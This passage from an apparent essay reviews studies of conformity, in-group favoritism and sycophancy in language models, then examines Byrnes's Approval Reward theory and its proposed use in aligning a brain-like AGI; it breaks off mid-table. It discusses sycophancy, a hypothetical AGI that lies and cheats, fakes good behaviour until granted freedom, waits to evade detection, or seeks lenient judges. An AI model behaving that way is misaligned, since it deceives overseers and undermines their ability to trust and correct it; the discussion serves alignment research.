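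Human majorities were the exception: the models followed them about as often as unlabeled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may have kept them from discounting human opinions in the usual way. Alternatively, the models may already have treated unlabeled "participants" in a study as human, in which case the human label added no information. The second explanation seems better, because a model trained to defer to people should follow human majorities most often, but these models followed AI majorities more often. Researchers could check by asking the models who the unlabeled participants are.

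### One peer with the right answer

Asch found that a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. When Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one, without group labels, the models' average conformity barely changed, from 13.3 to 14.1 percent. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. With labels, the ally's group affected how much the models conformed.

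| | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong majority from own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Wrong majority from other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models were more likely to adopt their own group's wrong answer when an outsider gave the correct one. For example, they adopted the wrong answer on 17.4 percent of trials when all seven peers were AIs, but on 20.0 percent when six AIs were wrong and one human was right. A human reviewer who objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved could likewise make a model more likely to side with the AI reviewers.

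Soffer and colleagues contrast this with the way an ally helps people resist a majority, but Asch's ally had no group label. Self-categorization theory could explain the models' result quite well. A group becomes relevant when opinions divide along its boundary, as they did over British food. A lone outsider who disagrees with six insiders creates that kind of division.

Most of these effects shrank when the prompt asked the models to reason before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 percent. It was 8.1 percent with an in-group majority and 5.6 percent with an out-group majority, differences that could be due to chance. The color labels still had a small effect. An ally from the model's own group also had a small effect when the majority came from the other group, lowering conformity to 3.9 percent. But companies sometimes limit reasoning to save money, and a model's written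 explanation may omit the cue that changed its answer. All 12 models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the effects may differ in newer systems.

Soffer and colleagues also labeled peers by whether they were safety-aligned or had passed a safety audit. Models followed a wrong majority more when its members had these credentials, even when the prompt put the model itself in the uncertified group. This is the closest the experiment comes to a reference group that the model doesn't belong to. The model needn't have aspired to be like that group, though, because a certified system might reasonably seem more reliable, even if nobody had checked the certificate.

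### Votes with no right answer

A model that copies seven wrong answers may just be treating them as evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates this from conforming to gain acceptance. The experiment used votes with no correct answer, such as whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other. The researchers then changed a sentence about the social situation and counted how often the model voted with its colleagues.

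In the first test, the sentence said either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each member's vote. In two further tests, everyone would always see the votes. One varied whether the vote would count in the model's performance review, and the other compared regular teammates with temporary collaborators.

| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
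| GPT-4o | More conformity | More | More |
| GPT-4o mini | More | More | More |
| Gemini 2.5 | More | More | More |
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no change | Much more | More |
| Llama 3.1 70B | More, reaching 100% | More | No increase possible |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No change | No change | No change |

The smallest model also ignored colleagues who had seen the room and noted its colors and lighting, so it may just be influenced little by anyone. The other five conformed more in that case, which shows they respond to information as well as to social pressure.

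The secret and named ballots differ only in whether the vote is public, so learning something about fruit can't explain why the models conformed more in the named ballot. But a model can reproduce the way people behave in public without wanting anyone's approval. It has no job to lose, but its training text must contain many meetings in which people went along with their colleagues, and a sentence about a performance review makes such a scene easy to recognize.

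To look for a difference between the two kinds of conformity, Bito and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity with and without each sentence. The sentence about the named ballot and the one about well-informed colleagues changed activity in the early layers in different directions. This is weak evidence of separate motives, because we would expect a model to process sentences with different meanings differently.

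They also found that peers can change whom a model follows. Some prompts included a record of old meetings in which others repeatedly backed one speaker, agent_57, whose proposals then won the vote. Four of the six models were more likely to follow agent_57 on the fruit than a speaker who did not appear in the record. In the terms of the older research, the other members' support had made agent_57 a reference individual. When a different speaker shared only a shirt color with agent_57, three models followed that speaker more, one followed that speaker less and two never conformed. This is weak evidence that influence spreads through an irrelevant attribute.

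### Favoritism learned by watching

The models in both experiments had no real history with their peers. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents a shared history. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions about new divisions, with or without the record of those rounds. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Favoritism here means the points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the points it gives to the member of the other group.

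When agents could keep nothing for themselves, a group label alone typically produced about six points of favoritism in the models that responded to it. When they could keep points, the label's effect fell to about two points and the record of past rounds mattered more, adding 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Favoritism also extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never played.

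Chen concludes that labels matter little once giving means giving up points. This is plausible, but a language model has no use for points, and part of the change came from wording. In one model, deleting only the sentence "you receive nothing either way" lowered the share of decisions giving everything to one side, from more than half to a quarter. In some small and mid-sized models, a plainer prompt also removed the effect of history, so Chen makes the strong claim for only nine of the models.

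Chen replaced the record with invented histories to find out what the agents were inferring from it. The table shows the resulting favoritism in four of the models when the labels were hidden.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
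| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All the models favored the *other* group after they had seen their own group do so, which is hard to explain as loyalty to a label. Chen calls this conformity to what the group has done. Reciprocity may explain some of the effect, because insiders who favor outsiders also give less to the agent. But it doesn't explain favoring a newcomer from the agent's own group, since the agent isn't repaying that newcomer for anything.

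In the last column, each group had favored its own members, but the individual insider had been mean to the agent and the individual outsider had been generous. The four smallest OpenAI models still favored the insider, while the 11 stronger ones favored the outsider. Opus 5.5 was also unusual in copying generosity toward the other group much more readily than favoritism toward its own group.

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in nearly every decision of the live games, but the invented histories showed that this was not a firm principle. A group of agents that imitate one another can create the norm it then follows. Astra and the copies of it that made up the rest of the society all began each game with an even split, so Astra never saw anything else to imitate.

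### Who picked the group

In all three studies the experimenters gave the models an identity, and nearly always a group too. The models did not choose among several groups, as Newcomb's students could. In the AI and model-family tests, Soffer and colleagues did assign models to their real category, but the models had not chosen those categories either.

Chen came closest to offering agents a choice. In one version, three groups had unequal wealth, and every agent could move to another group for free and keep its wealth. Eight of the 15 OpenAI models never moved, and six others moved at most 10 percent of the time. Agents in the poor group seldom tried to join a rich one, usually explaining that their own group's members had been good to them. But when the richest other group invited them, GPT-4o mini always accepted and GPT-4o accepted 93 percent of the time, while six other models almost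 never accepted.

This is some evidence that being wanted can attract a model to a group, but the weaker models may have taken the invitation as a suggestion about what to do. After a move, agents mostly favored strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one, though some models still said they preferred the old group. For those models, the points and the questionnaire answers lead to opposite conclusions about whether they had changed reference groups.

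An agent could do all of this without wanting its group's approval. In Soffer's experiment the peers never saw the model's answer, so agreement could not have pleased them. A closer test would combine the named and secret ballots with group labels, as Abrams and colleagues did with people. If a model cared about its own group's approval, it should conform more to insiders when its vote is named than when it is secret, with no such increase for outsiders. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that the model was imitating human behavior. A change in votes also can't show that the model finds the good opinion of people it admires rewarding in itself, as it would under Approval Reward, the drive Byrnes proposes.

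### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, is better known and looks more like approval-seeking. Soffer and colleagues suggest that it probably comes from training, because the people whose preferences guide training tend to favor answers that agree with them. A user is therefore closer to a source of approval than seven scripted peers are, and it matters whether a model's agreement depends on who the user is.

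*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes an experiment in which users stated a wrong opinion to language models, sometimes also presenting themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. When users gave only an opinion, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. Claimed expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. A person who wanted the approval of people they admired would presumably distinguish more sharply between an expert and a beginner.

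*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes this result. It argues that the earlier experiment described only levels of skill, which carry less authority than a recognized position, and that models may discount what users claim about themselves. Its prompts instead attribute the opinion to a third person, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question, and it concludes that sycophancy then rises with authority. But following a physician on a medical question is often sensible, and the physician in the prompt is not the user. The result may therefore show only that models weigh evidence by its source, not that they want to please anyone.

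A characteristic unrelated to knowledge would make a cleaner test. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports no significant association between users' demographics and how much models agreed with them. Most of the models did agree more when given earlier conversations with the user or a stored profile. But in some of them, invented conversations unrelated to the user increased agreement about as much, so these models were probably responding to the extra context rather than to the person.

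## Byrnes's account of whose approval feels rewarding

It is hard to say whether a language model wants anyone's approval, partly because it isn't clear what it means for people to want approval. Byrnes's answer is that people find the good opinion of certain others pleasant in itself, much as a hungry person finds food pleasant, and he has sketched a brain circuit that would produce this pleasure. His theory includes a rule for whose opinion counts, which Kuhn complained that the successors of James and Cooley had never supplied.

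Byrnes takes his vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program tries things and receives a number after each attempt, high for good results and low for bad ones. A rule called the reward function produces the numbers, and the program gradually does more of whatever has earned high ones. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in a similar way. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, such as the one a hungry mouse gets from eating cheese, rather than the cheese itself. An innate drive is an inborn circuit that produces such signals, and people probably have dozens of them. Desires are learned. Whatever someone was thinking about just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, and stops seeming good if the rewards stop.

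Byrnes calls one family of these signals Approval Reward. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* illustrates it with a woman called Zoe. When you and Zoe are paying attention to each other, you feel good if she seems to feel good and bad if she seems to feel bad. You therefore come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Imagining her reaction when she isn't there has the same effect, but more weakly.

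### How a brain could detect approval

Nobody is born with a concept of Zoe, or of being admired for a good joke. People learn these concepts, and an inborn circuit has no obvious way to pick them out from everything else they have learned. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the brain gets around this in several steps:

1. Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact.
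2. This response pulls attention toward that person and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of one's own body.
3. Any thought about feelings that is active at that moment is therefore probably about how the other person feels.
4. Another part of the brain has already learned to connect such thoughts with one's own pleasure or displeasure. Its output now indicates whether the other person seems pleased.
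5. An inborn circuit converts that output into a reward, after adjusting it for who the person is.

These steps alone would make you want Zoe to be happy, whatever she was happy about. They lead you to want her approval because the circuit responds most strongly when somebody looks you in the eye or calls your name, and at those moments they are nearly always thinking about you. So you mostly learn to want Zoe to feel good *about you*. Byrnes divides the resulting rewards into four kinds.

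| | They are thinking about you | They are not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

In Byrnes's account, one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish to be liked, but his impression is that people who have a lot of one often don't have a lot of the other. He thinks this is because different things set the circuit off in different people. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, will learn to care more about being liked than about other people's happiness. This would mean that thrill-seekers, who tend to have weak arousal, care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, though Byrnes says he hasn't checked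 this.

### Friends and idols

The adjustment in the last step depends on two things. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. The other is bodily arousal, the jolt of alertness that comes with noticing someone, which tracks how important the encounter feels. Byrnes calls the people who score high on both "friends and idols". As a rough formula:

reward ≈ friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × how pleased the person seems

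Suppose Maria gives a public talk and someone tells her, with obvious irritation, that it was badly prepared. Let the friend-or-enemy setting range from −1 to 1 and arousal from 0 to 1, and count the critic's displeasure as −1. The numbers below are invented.

| Critic | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A friend she admires | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 |
| An unimportant stranger | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
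| An enemy | −0.8 | 0.7 | +0.56 |

The friend's remark ruins her evening, but she soon forgets the stranger's. She rather enjoys having annoyed her enemy and may try to do it again. If the enemy had been delighted by the bad talk, the last figure would be −0.56, even though the enemy's opinion of the talk would be the same. In this theory, people react directly only to how others seem to *feel*, so others' opinions affect them only through those apparent feelings.

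The formula is too simple in two ways. Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that suppress each other, so a person's behavior may change abruptly when they start to see a friend as an enemy, or the reverse. Very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, which may be why some people find praise from a celebrity almost unbearable.

Byrnes thinks someone's admiration feels better the more that seems to be at stake when you deal with them, provided you don't see them as an enemy. He used to think it depended on how much you admired them. In his example, he feels equally warm toward a neighbor and a boss, but reacts more strongly to the boss, who has more power over his life. Your admiration for them still matters, because an idol who snubs you can hurt you badly, but it is only one of several reasons a person may seem important. Height may be another, since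 a tall person could win a fight. Byrnes's nine-year-old badly wanted to impress his parents, but barely cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him.

Under the new rule, whose approval people want depends more on their circumstances. Maria may choose her idols, but she probably didn't choose her boss, and on Byrnes's account she can't help caring what the boss thinks. The friend-or-enemy setting also depends partly on events, because people tend to see those who bring them good things as friends. Byrnes still leaves some room for choice, because how people see someone depends on what they pay attention to, which they partly control. Someone who thinks first of the people Genghis Khan killed and then of his talent as a leader may switch within one sentence from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend. People tend to settle on whichever view feels better.

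### Five ways to avoid the sting

Byrnes lists five ways in which another person's suffering can fail to arouse sympathy, and thinks disapproval can fail to hurt in the same ways. Suppose Maria's colleagues dislike her new research. Their dislike won't bother her in any of these cases:

- She isn't paying attention to them.
- She pays attention, but not in a way that makes her react to them as people, for instance by treating their objections as lines in a spreadsheet.
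- She sees them as enemies.
- She sees them as unimportant, which weakens the sting but may not remove it.
- She thinks they like the work.

Disapproval is unpleasant, so people have a motive to bring one of these about. Maria may stop mentioning the research at lunch, decide that her colleagues are jealous or second-rate, or mistake their politeness for enthusiasm. She may also drift away from them and find friends who think the work is exciting. The conservative senior at Bennington who shut out the liberals seems to have used the first method for years.

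This is a plausible reason why people so often end up in groups that agree with them, but it leaves open why anyone ever listens to critics. Byrnes discusses a similar question about sympathy, which is why people don't always look away from a suffering friend. One of his answers is that anxiety pulls their attention back to whatever is worrying them. Presumably the same applies to Maria, who may be unable to stop thinking about a colleague's frown. Love and the general wish for company may also keep people near those who disapprove of them.

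Powerful people can avoid disapproval more easily than most because they can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant to be around. Byrnes thinks their subordinates' own wish for approval makes this worse, because a powerful person seems so important to those around them that even a frank adviser will feel a strong pull to please them. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but he has felt this pull when talking to famous people he admires. A president surrounded by flatterers may have picked them or may have turned honest people into flatterers, and we can't tell which from how the advisers behave now. Researchers could compare advisers a leader appointed with those the leader inherited and couldn't dismiss. If the inherited advisers also became less candid over time, the leader's choice of advisers couldn't be the whole explanation.

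### Judges who aren't there

Approval from an imagined audience can feel rewarding because of how the brain generalizes. Byrnes gives the example of an inborn alarm that responds to spiders. If it responded only to a spider in view, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem. Brains avoid this mistake because they also learn which thoughts go with spiders, and those thoughts can set off the alarm by themselves. In the same way, the thought of a friend's approval can bring a little of the pleasure of actually getting it.

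Byrnes believes that most people imagine being seen by someone who matters to them perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that the result is what we call pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel slightly pleased when you put on a pair, because at the back of your mind you imagine your friends looking at you. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him praised a blog post, he wanted to reread it at once. He concluded that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph.

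The judge need not be able to find out what a person does. People may care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and James's converts appealed to a similar higher tribunal. Byrnes also expects people to feel some reluctance to break a friend's rules even when they are sure nobody will know. He compares this to the nervousness you might feel sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if you were certain it couldn't get out.

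The theory also suggests how wanting a group's approval could lead someone to adopt its values. When people think about themselves, they tend to picture themselves as others would see them. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire solitary walkers and laugh at bookworms, he will enjoy thinking of himself as a walker but not as a reader. He will then regard walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, the reverse would happen. The liberal senior at Bennington said that she first took up liberal opinions for their prestige and came to hold them sincerely, which is roughly what we would expect from this account.

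Byrnes's account may also help explain anticipatory socialization. He thinks an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor studies chemistry because being a future doctor already feels admirable, not because of a reward 15 years away. Merton's private who adopted the officers' values might have felt the same kind of immediate reward.

### How good is the evidence?

Neuroscientists have good evidence that people value signs of approval much as they value food or money. This supports the general idea that approval is rewarding, but not the specific circuit Byrnes proposes. Nobody has identified the neurons that would represent friend and enemy, or that would signal "I am thinking of another person". Byrnes guesses that they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that researchers haven't yet studied. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he supports this guess by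 comparison with hunger. One small group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the sensation of hunger, makes food rewarding and reduces fertility. Rodent experiments also show that such groups can control inborn social reactions.

This makes a circuit of the right general kind plausible, but it doesn't show much more. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly toward it, which looks like an effect of the friend-or-enemy setting. But Byrnes admits that something simpler could explain rats' helpfulness, such as an inborn liking for the squeaks of happy rats. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His theory has also changed quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier accounts, advising readers to skip most of it.

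A more serious worry is that the theory can explain too much. A commenter on *Social drives 1* asked about people who admire a rival, and Byrnes replied that they switch rapidly between seeing the rival as a friend and as an enemy. The commenter then proposed several experiments, but Byrnes doubted that any of them would settle much. For example, if people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding it. Byrnes deserves credit for admitting this, but it means that neither result would support the theory.

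Independent measurement, Hyman's remedy for hidden reference groups, should work here too. Arousal is the easier of the two settings to measure, because a person's pupils widen within about a second. Researchers could show Maria photographs of people she knows, measure how much her pupils widen, and ask whom she regards as a friend. Weeks later they could record how she reacts to criticism from each person. It would be evidence against the theory if her earlier responses didn't predict which criticism hurt.

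### Why people punish rule-breakers

Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward leads people to enforce norms as well as follow them. If your friends admire honesty, attacking a liar in front of them makes them associate you with honesty. Another commenter objected that this works only if people already know that those who value honesty punish liars. If nobody had ever punished a liar, your friends would have no reason to take your attack as a sign of honesty, so you would have no reason to expect their approval. Approval could therefore sustain the practice of punishment but couldn't have started it.

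Byrnes replied that punishment might have begun for other reasons. First, people clash over things that have nothing to do with norms. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that when one person is angry at another, they usually dislike what the other is doing.

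Because of this common knowledge, anger can also show other people what someone values. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris concludes that Carol must care about honesty too. Carol expects Doris to think so, and that expectation feels good. The same explanation applies to harmless offenses such as wearing the wrong jeans, which the commenter had thought especially hard to explain.

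The commenter found this plausible, and it seems to answer the objection. However, it depends on how Alice comes to see Beth as an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out that mechanism in detail. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* offers a simpler starting point. It argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval began to pass norms on by acting as reward and punishment. If a spontaneous frown is already a punishment, nobody had to decide to punish. But this does more to explain how a norm could spread than why Carol would go out of her way to attack Ella.

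### Skilled models and the fear of exclusion

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offer the best-known rival explanation of why people seek the approval of some individuals. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), they argue that natural selection favored people who copied the most successful members of their group. A learner needs to get close to a good hunter to copy his methods, so people evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to those they wanted to learn from. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this prestige from dominance, in which people defer out of fear.

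Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men with a reputation as hunters were better archers, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters earned respect, but men whom villagers called important for their personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. Students who thought they had little expertise gave more help to the experts in their project groups, as the theory predicts. Chellappoo (2021) argued that participants in two studies cited as evidence of a bias toward copying prestigious people might simply have been pursuing their goals sensibly.

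The two theories may be compatible on age. Henrich and Gil-White expected older people to have more prestige because they have had longer to learn, while Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and find 40-year-olds embarrassing. But Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that age loses its value as a sign of useful knowledge when a society changes quickly, and a 17-year-old probably does know more than a 40-year-old about getting through high school in 2026.

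Both theories could be true, since Henrich and Gil-White ask why evolution would produce such a tendency, while Byrnes asks how the brain carries it out. But they differ on whose approval should feel best. An apprentice carpenter might know a brilliant retired craftsman who has no say over her career, and work for a man who can't cut a joint but will decide whether to renew her contract. She likes both men. If people seek approval in order to learn, the craftsman's praise should please her more, and she should respond to the owner's with only dutiful politeness. On Byrnes's account, the owner's praise may please her just as much or more, because more depends on him. An experimenter would have to measure how pleased she feels rather than how politely she responds, since she has good reason to be polite to the owner in either case.

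One result among the Tsimane is weak evidence for Byrnes's account. When researchers asked villagers to name the important men, 72 percent of the nominations went to men in formal positions. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that the question confuses power with prestige. That is a fair criticism of the result as a test of Henrich and Gil-White's theory, but in Byrnes's theory power is one of the things that make a person's approval worth having. The evidence is weak because the villagers didn't say whose approval they wanted.

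In the 1990s, the psychologist Mark Leary argued that self-esteem works as a sociometer, a gauge of how much other people value and accept us. It falls when we are in danger of exclusion, and the bad feeling prompts us to repair the relationship. Approval matters in Leary's theory as a sign that we still belong, whereas in Byrnes's theory Zoe's pleasure is rewarding by itself and a secure place in her life is a welcome side effect.

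The two theories differ most clearly on enemies. Byrnes's rule implies that an enemy's displeasure should feel harmless or even pleasant, while a simple gauge of acceptance might fall no matter who does the rejecting. In 2007 the psychologists Karen Gonsalkorale and Kipling Williams published an experiment in which people played an online ball-tossing game with players who supposedly belonged to their own political side, a rival side or the Ku Klux Klan. Being left out hurt about as much in all three cases.

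This counts against Byrnes's account, but not decisively. The players were faceless, so participants may have known that they were playing with racists without reacting to them as enemies. Byrnes also treats loneliness as a separate drive, so being left out may hurt because it is lonely rather than because anyone disapproves. A fairer test would have the despised players include the participant in the game while showing their contempt. If their contempt hurt as much as contempt from friends, the friend-or-enemy setting would be hard to keep in the theory.

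## Would an AGI driven by approval choose its judges as people do?

Byrnes studies human approval because he wants to know whether designers should build something like it into a machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that researchers have worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a brain-like AGI. It learns from rewards much as he thinks people do, is already powerful, and lies and cheats whenever that earns it reward. The researchers ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead. They are in a hurry because the AGI needs little computing power and other groups will probably build their own within a year or two.

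*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that endorses Byrnes's approach, explains that he divides the brain into two systems. One learns from experience, and the other, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. In an AGI, the designers would write the second system. Byrnes considers including both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He worries that a very powerful machine with sympathy alone, wanting only to make people feel good, might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes that a wish for approval would restrain it by leading it to take pride in honesty and in respecting what people want.

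An AGI of this kind would want approval only if programmers wrote that into its reward function. Byrnes admits in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that nobody knows how to do this yet. An obvious shortcut is to have someone press a reward button whenever the machine follows a rule, but he thinks this would only teach it to want people to *notice* it following rules. Language models show some signs of wanting approval because they learn by imitating people, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to become AGI. He writes of his favorite version of his own plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

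### Whom the machine would treat as a person

Byrnes thinks designers could have much more influence over whom an AGI admires than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. The AGI would first need concepts of human feelings that the reward function can find. It might form them by watching a lot of video, and programmers would then look inside the AGI and label them. Software that recognizes faces and voices would signal to the reward function when the AGI was paying attention to a person. Finally, the AGI would talk with live people, who would set it problems and say "great!" when it solved them. Video alone could teach it sympathy but not a wish for approval, since nobody in a recording is thinking about the AGI.

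The same software could recognize particular people, so designers could decide whose approval mattered most. They would control two of the three terms in Byrnes's formula, whether a person seems to be a friend and how important that person seems, but not how pleased the person is. Byrnes is inclined to make the AGI see everyone as at least slightly a friend, so that it would never enjoy hurting or provoking anyone. But he worries that an AGI with no spite might fail to understand spiteful people. A commenter on the notes suspects that whatever process gives an AGI friends will also give it enemies, and that a more capable system would resist attempts to separate the two.

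All this assumes that the AGI treats the right beings as people. Humans have inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which respond reliably to family members and never to bacteria. People differ over the beings in between. Some care about the feelings of flies, and someone who has always ignored bees may start to care about them because their friends do. An AGI with detectors that are too narrow might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, while one with detectors that are too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans alone and rely on people's concern for animals to protect the animals.

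An AGI might also count everyone but give some people very little weight. The same commenter imagines an AGI devoted to national security that cares less about people the further they are from its own side. If its concern falls with the square of distance, someone three times as far away matters a ninth as much. If it falls with the fourth power, that person matters 1/81 as much. Both AGIs would recognize every human as a person, but the second would give most foreigners almost no weight.

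A more basic objection, from a reader of Byrnes's earlier work, is that approval affects behavior only if the recipient values whoever gives it. Birds have preferences, but people don't choose their lunch to please them. An AGI might see humans the same way and care only about the opinions of other AGIs. Byrnes answered that programmers would have many settings to adjust, some with no counterpart in human brains, and that one can't discuss the problem properly without a more concrete plan.

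That answer is better than it sounds. In Byrnes's theory, inborn circuits, rather than reasoning, make somebody's approval feel worth having, and an AGI's designers would write its equivalent of those circuits. But people also learn to get around their circuits, as Maria could by treating her colleagues' objections as lines in a spreadsheet. An AGI that dealt with millions of users as data would get a lot of practice at doing the same.

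### The human mechanisms in a machine

Byrnes's notes bear directly on three of the reasons people choose one reference group over another, though he doesn't go through those reasons and ask which would apply to an AGI. For the others, we have to infer from the evidence about people whether they would apply to the AGI he describes.

| What draws people to a group | What it depends on in people | What designers could control in an AGI | Basis |
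|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Having others near one's own level | Whether other AIs count as judges | Inference |
| Exposure | Work, neighborhood and media | Whom it talks to, but not whose opinion it imagines | Byrnes, with some inference |
| Self-protection or improvement | Painful disapproval, a wish to do better, and some freedom to choose | Who judges each piece of work | Inference |
| Aspiration | A higher group that might admit them | Whether good behavior earns more freedom | Inference |
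| Fit with values | Values that came before the group | The value, but not the people | Byrnes, with some inference |
| Admiration | Liking someone and finding them important | The people, but not how it pleases them | Byrnes |

An AGI that looked for others near its own level, as Festinger's runner does, would probably compare itself with other machines. Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks a hundred times faster than he does, so its equals would be other AGIs, especially copies of itself. This might be harmless if the AGI only compared itself with the copies and took its values from another group, as people often do.

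The danger is that the AGI might also want the copies' approval. A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is an AI training method that Byrnes rejects), suspects that people want approval from the whole group they identify with. If a group of AIs did the same, their values might drift away from human ones with nobody outside the group to correct them. Designers could try to prevent this by making only humans' approval count. But if the software recognizes humans by their faces and voices, it might also respond to an AI with a realistic face on a video call.

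An AGI's exposure to possible judges is easier to control, at least at first. The Air Force Academy could choose a student's squadron but not his friends, whereas an AGI in training would meet only the people its designers introduced. However, the AGI that Byrnes prefers could read every book and website. People often seek the approval of judges they know only from reading, and an AGI might too, so it could care most about what someone like Spinoza would think even if its designers chose everyone who spoke to it.

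People also choose reference groups to protect their self-esteem, and an AGI with Approval Reward would have a similar motive, because disapproval would lower its reward. Suppose two people judge its work, and the designers have given them equal weight, so that either one's approval earns a reward of +0.81 and either one's disapproval earns −0.81. Hugh likes four answers in ten, while Ivy likes nine in ten. An answer therefore earns an average of −0.16 from Hugh and +0.65 from Ivy. If the AGI can choose, it will take its work to Ivy, much as powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers.

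Byrnes suggests making it rewarding for the AGI simply to pay attention to people. This would give it a reason not to ignore Hugh, but no reason to prefer him to Ivy. Designers would have to assign the judge for each task and prevent the AGI from influencing the assignment. They also can't rely on a wish to improve to bring the AGI back to Hugh. People look to those who do better partly to learn from them, and in many fields an AGI might soon have no human left to learn from.

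An AGI can't become human, so if Merton was right that people seldom look up to groups they can't enter, it would have little reason to prepare for membership. But a company could easily give it something else to aspire to by granting well-behaved systems more freedom, such as control over money or permission to work unsupervised. The company's managers would then have the problem that Stouffer's staff had in telling Joe from Carl, because a machine that was only pretending could give the same answers as either of them.

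Promotion would then be a very poor test, because the pretender has a reason to behave well until it gets what it wants. Similarly, Byrnes expects that a ruthless AGI restrained only by the fear of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. Designers could remove the incentive by deciding in advance how much freedom each system will ever have, but a company that had spent a fortune on an apparently trustworthy AGI would find it hard to stick to those limits.

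### Two routes to pride

The two remaining mechanisms, admiration and fit with values, correspond to Byrnes's "person-first" and "desire-first" routes to pride. His example is Bob, who is proud of knowing a lot about wine. In the person-first version, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities think wine experts are wonderful, so he becomes one. In the desire-first version, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. When he sees someone talk enthusiastically about it, he gets excited too, and the excitement turns into admiration for that person. He then imagines how such people would see him and feels proud of his own expertise.

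Byrnes thinks that in the desire-first route, people may also mix up their own delight in a subject with their sense of how the listener feels. He gives the example of a boy who begs an adult to watch him beat a videogame boss and is overjoyed afterwards, although the adult has twice said he doesn't care. Byrnes used to attribute this to a false belief that other people share one's tastes. A clever AGI would soon correct such a belief, and the effect would disappear. He now leans toward thinking that the mixing happens without any false belief, in which case it could last, but he is still unsure.

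The person-first route seems to suit designers because they can decide that the AGI will admire Hugh, but they can't decide which of his preferences it will learn to satisfy. Suppose Hugh cares about honesty and talks with the AGI a hundred times. These invented figures show how he reacts.

| What the AGI does | Hugh is pleased | Hugh is displeased |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers honestly | 75 | 10 |
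| Bluffs | 12 | 3 |

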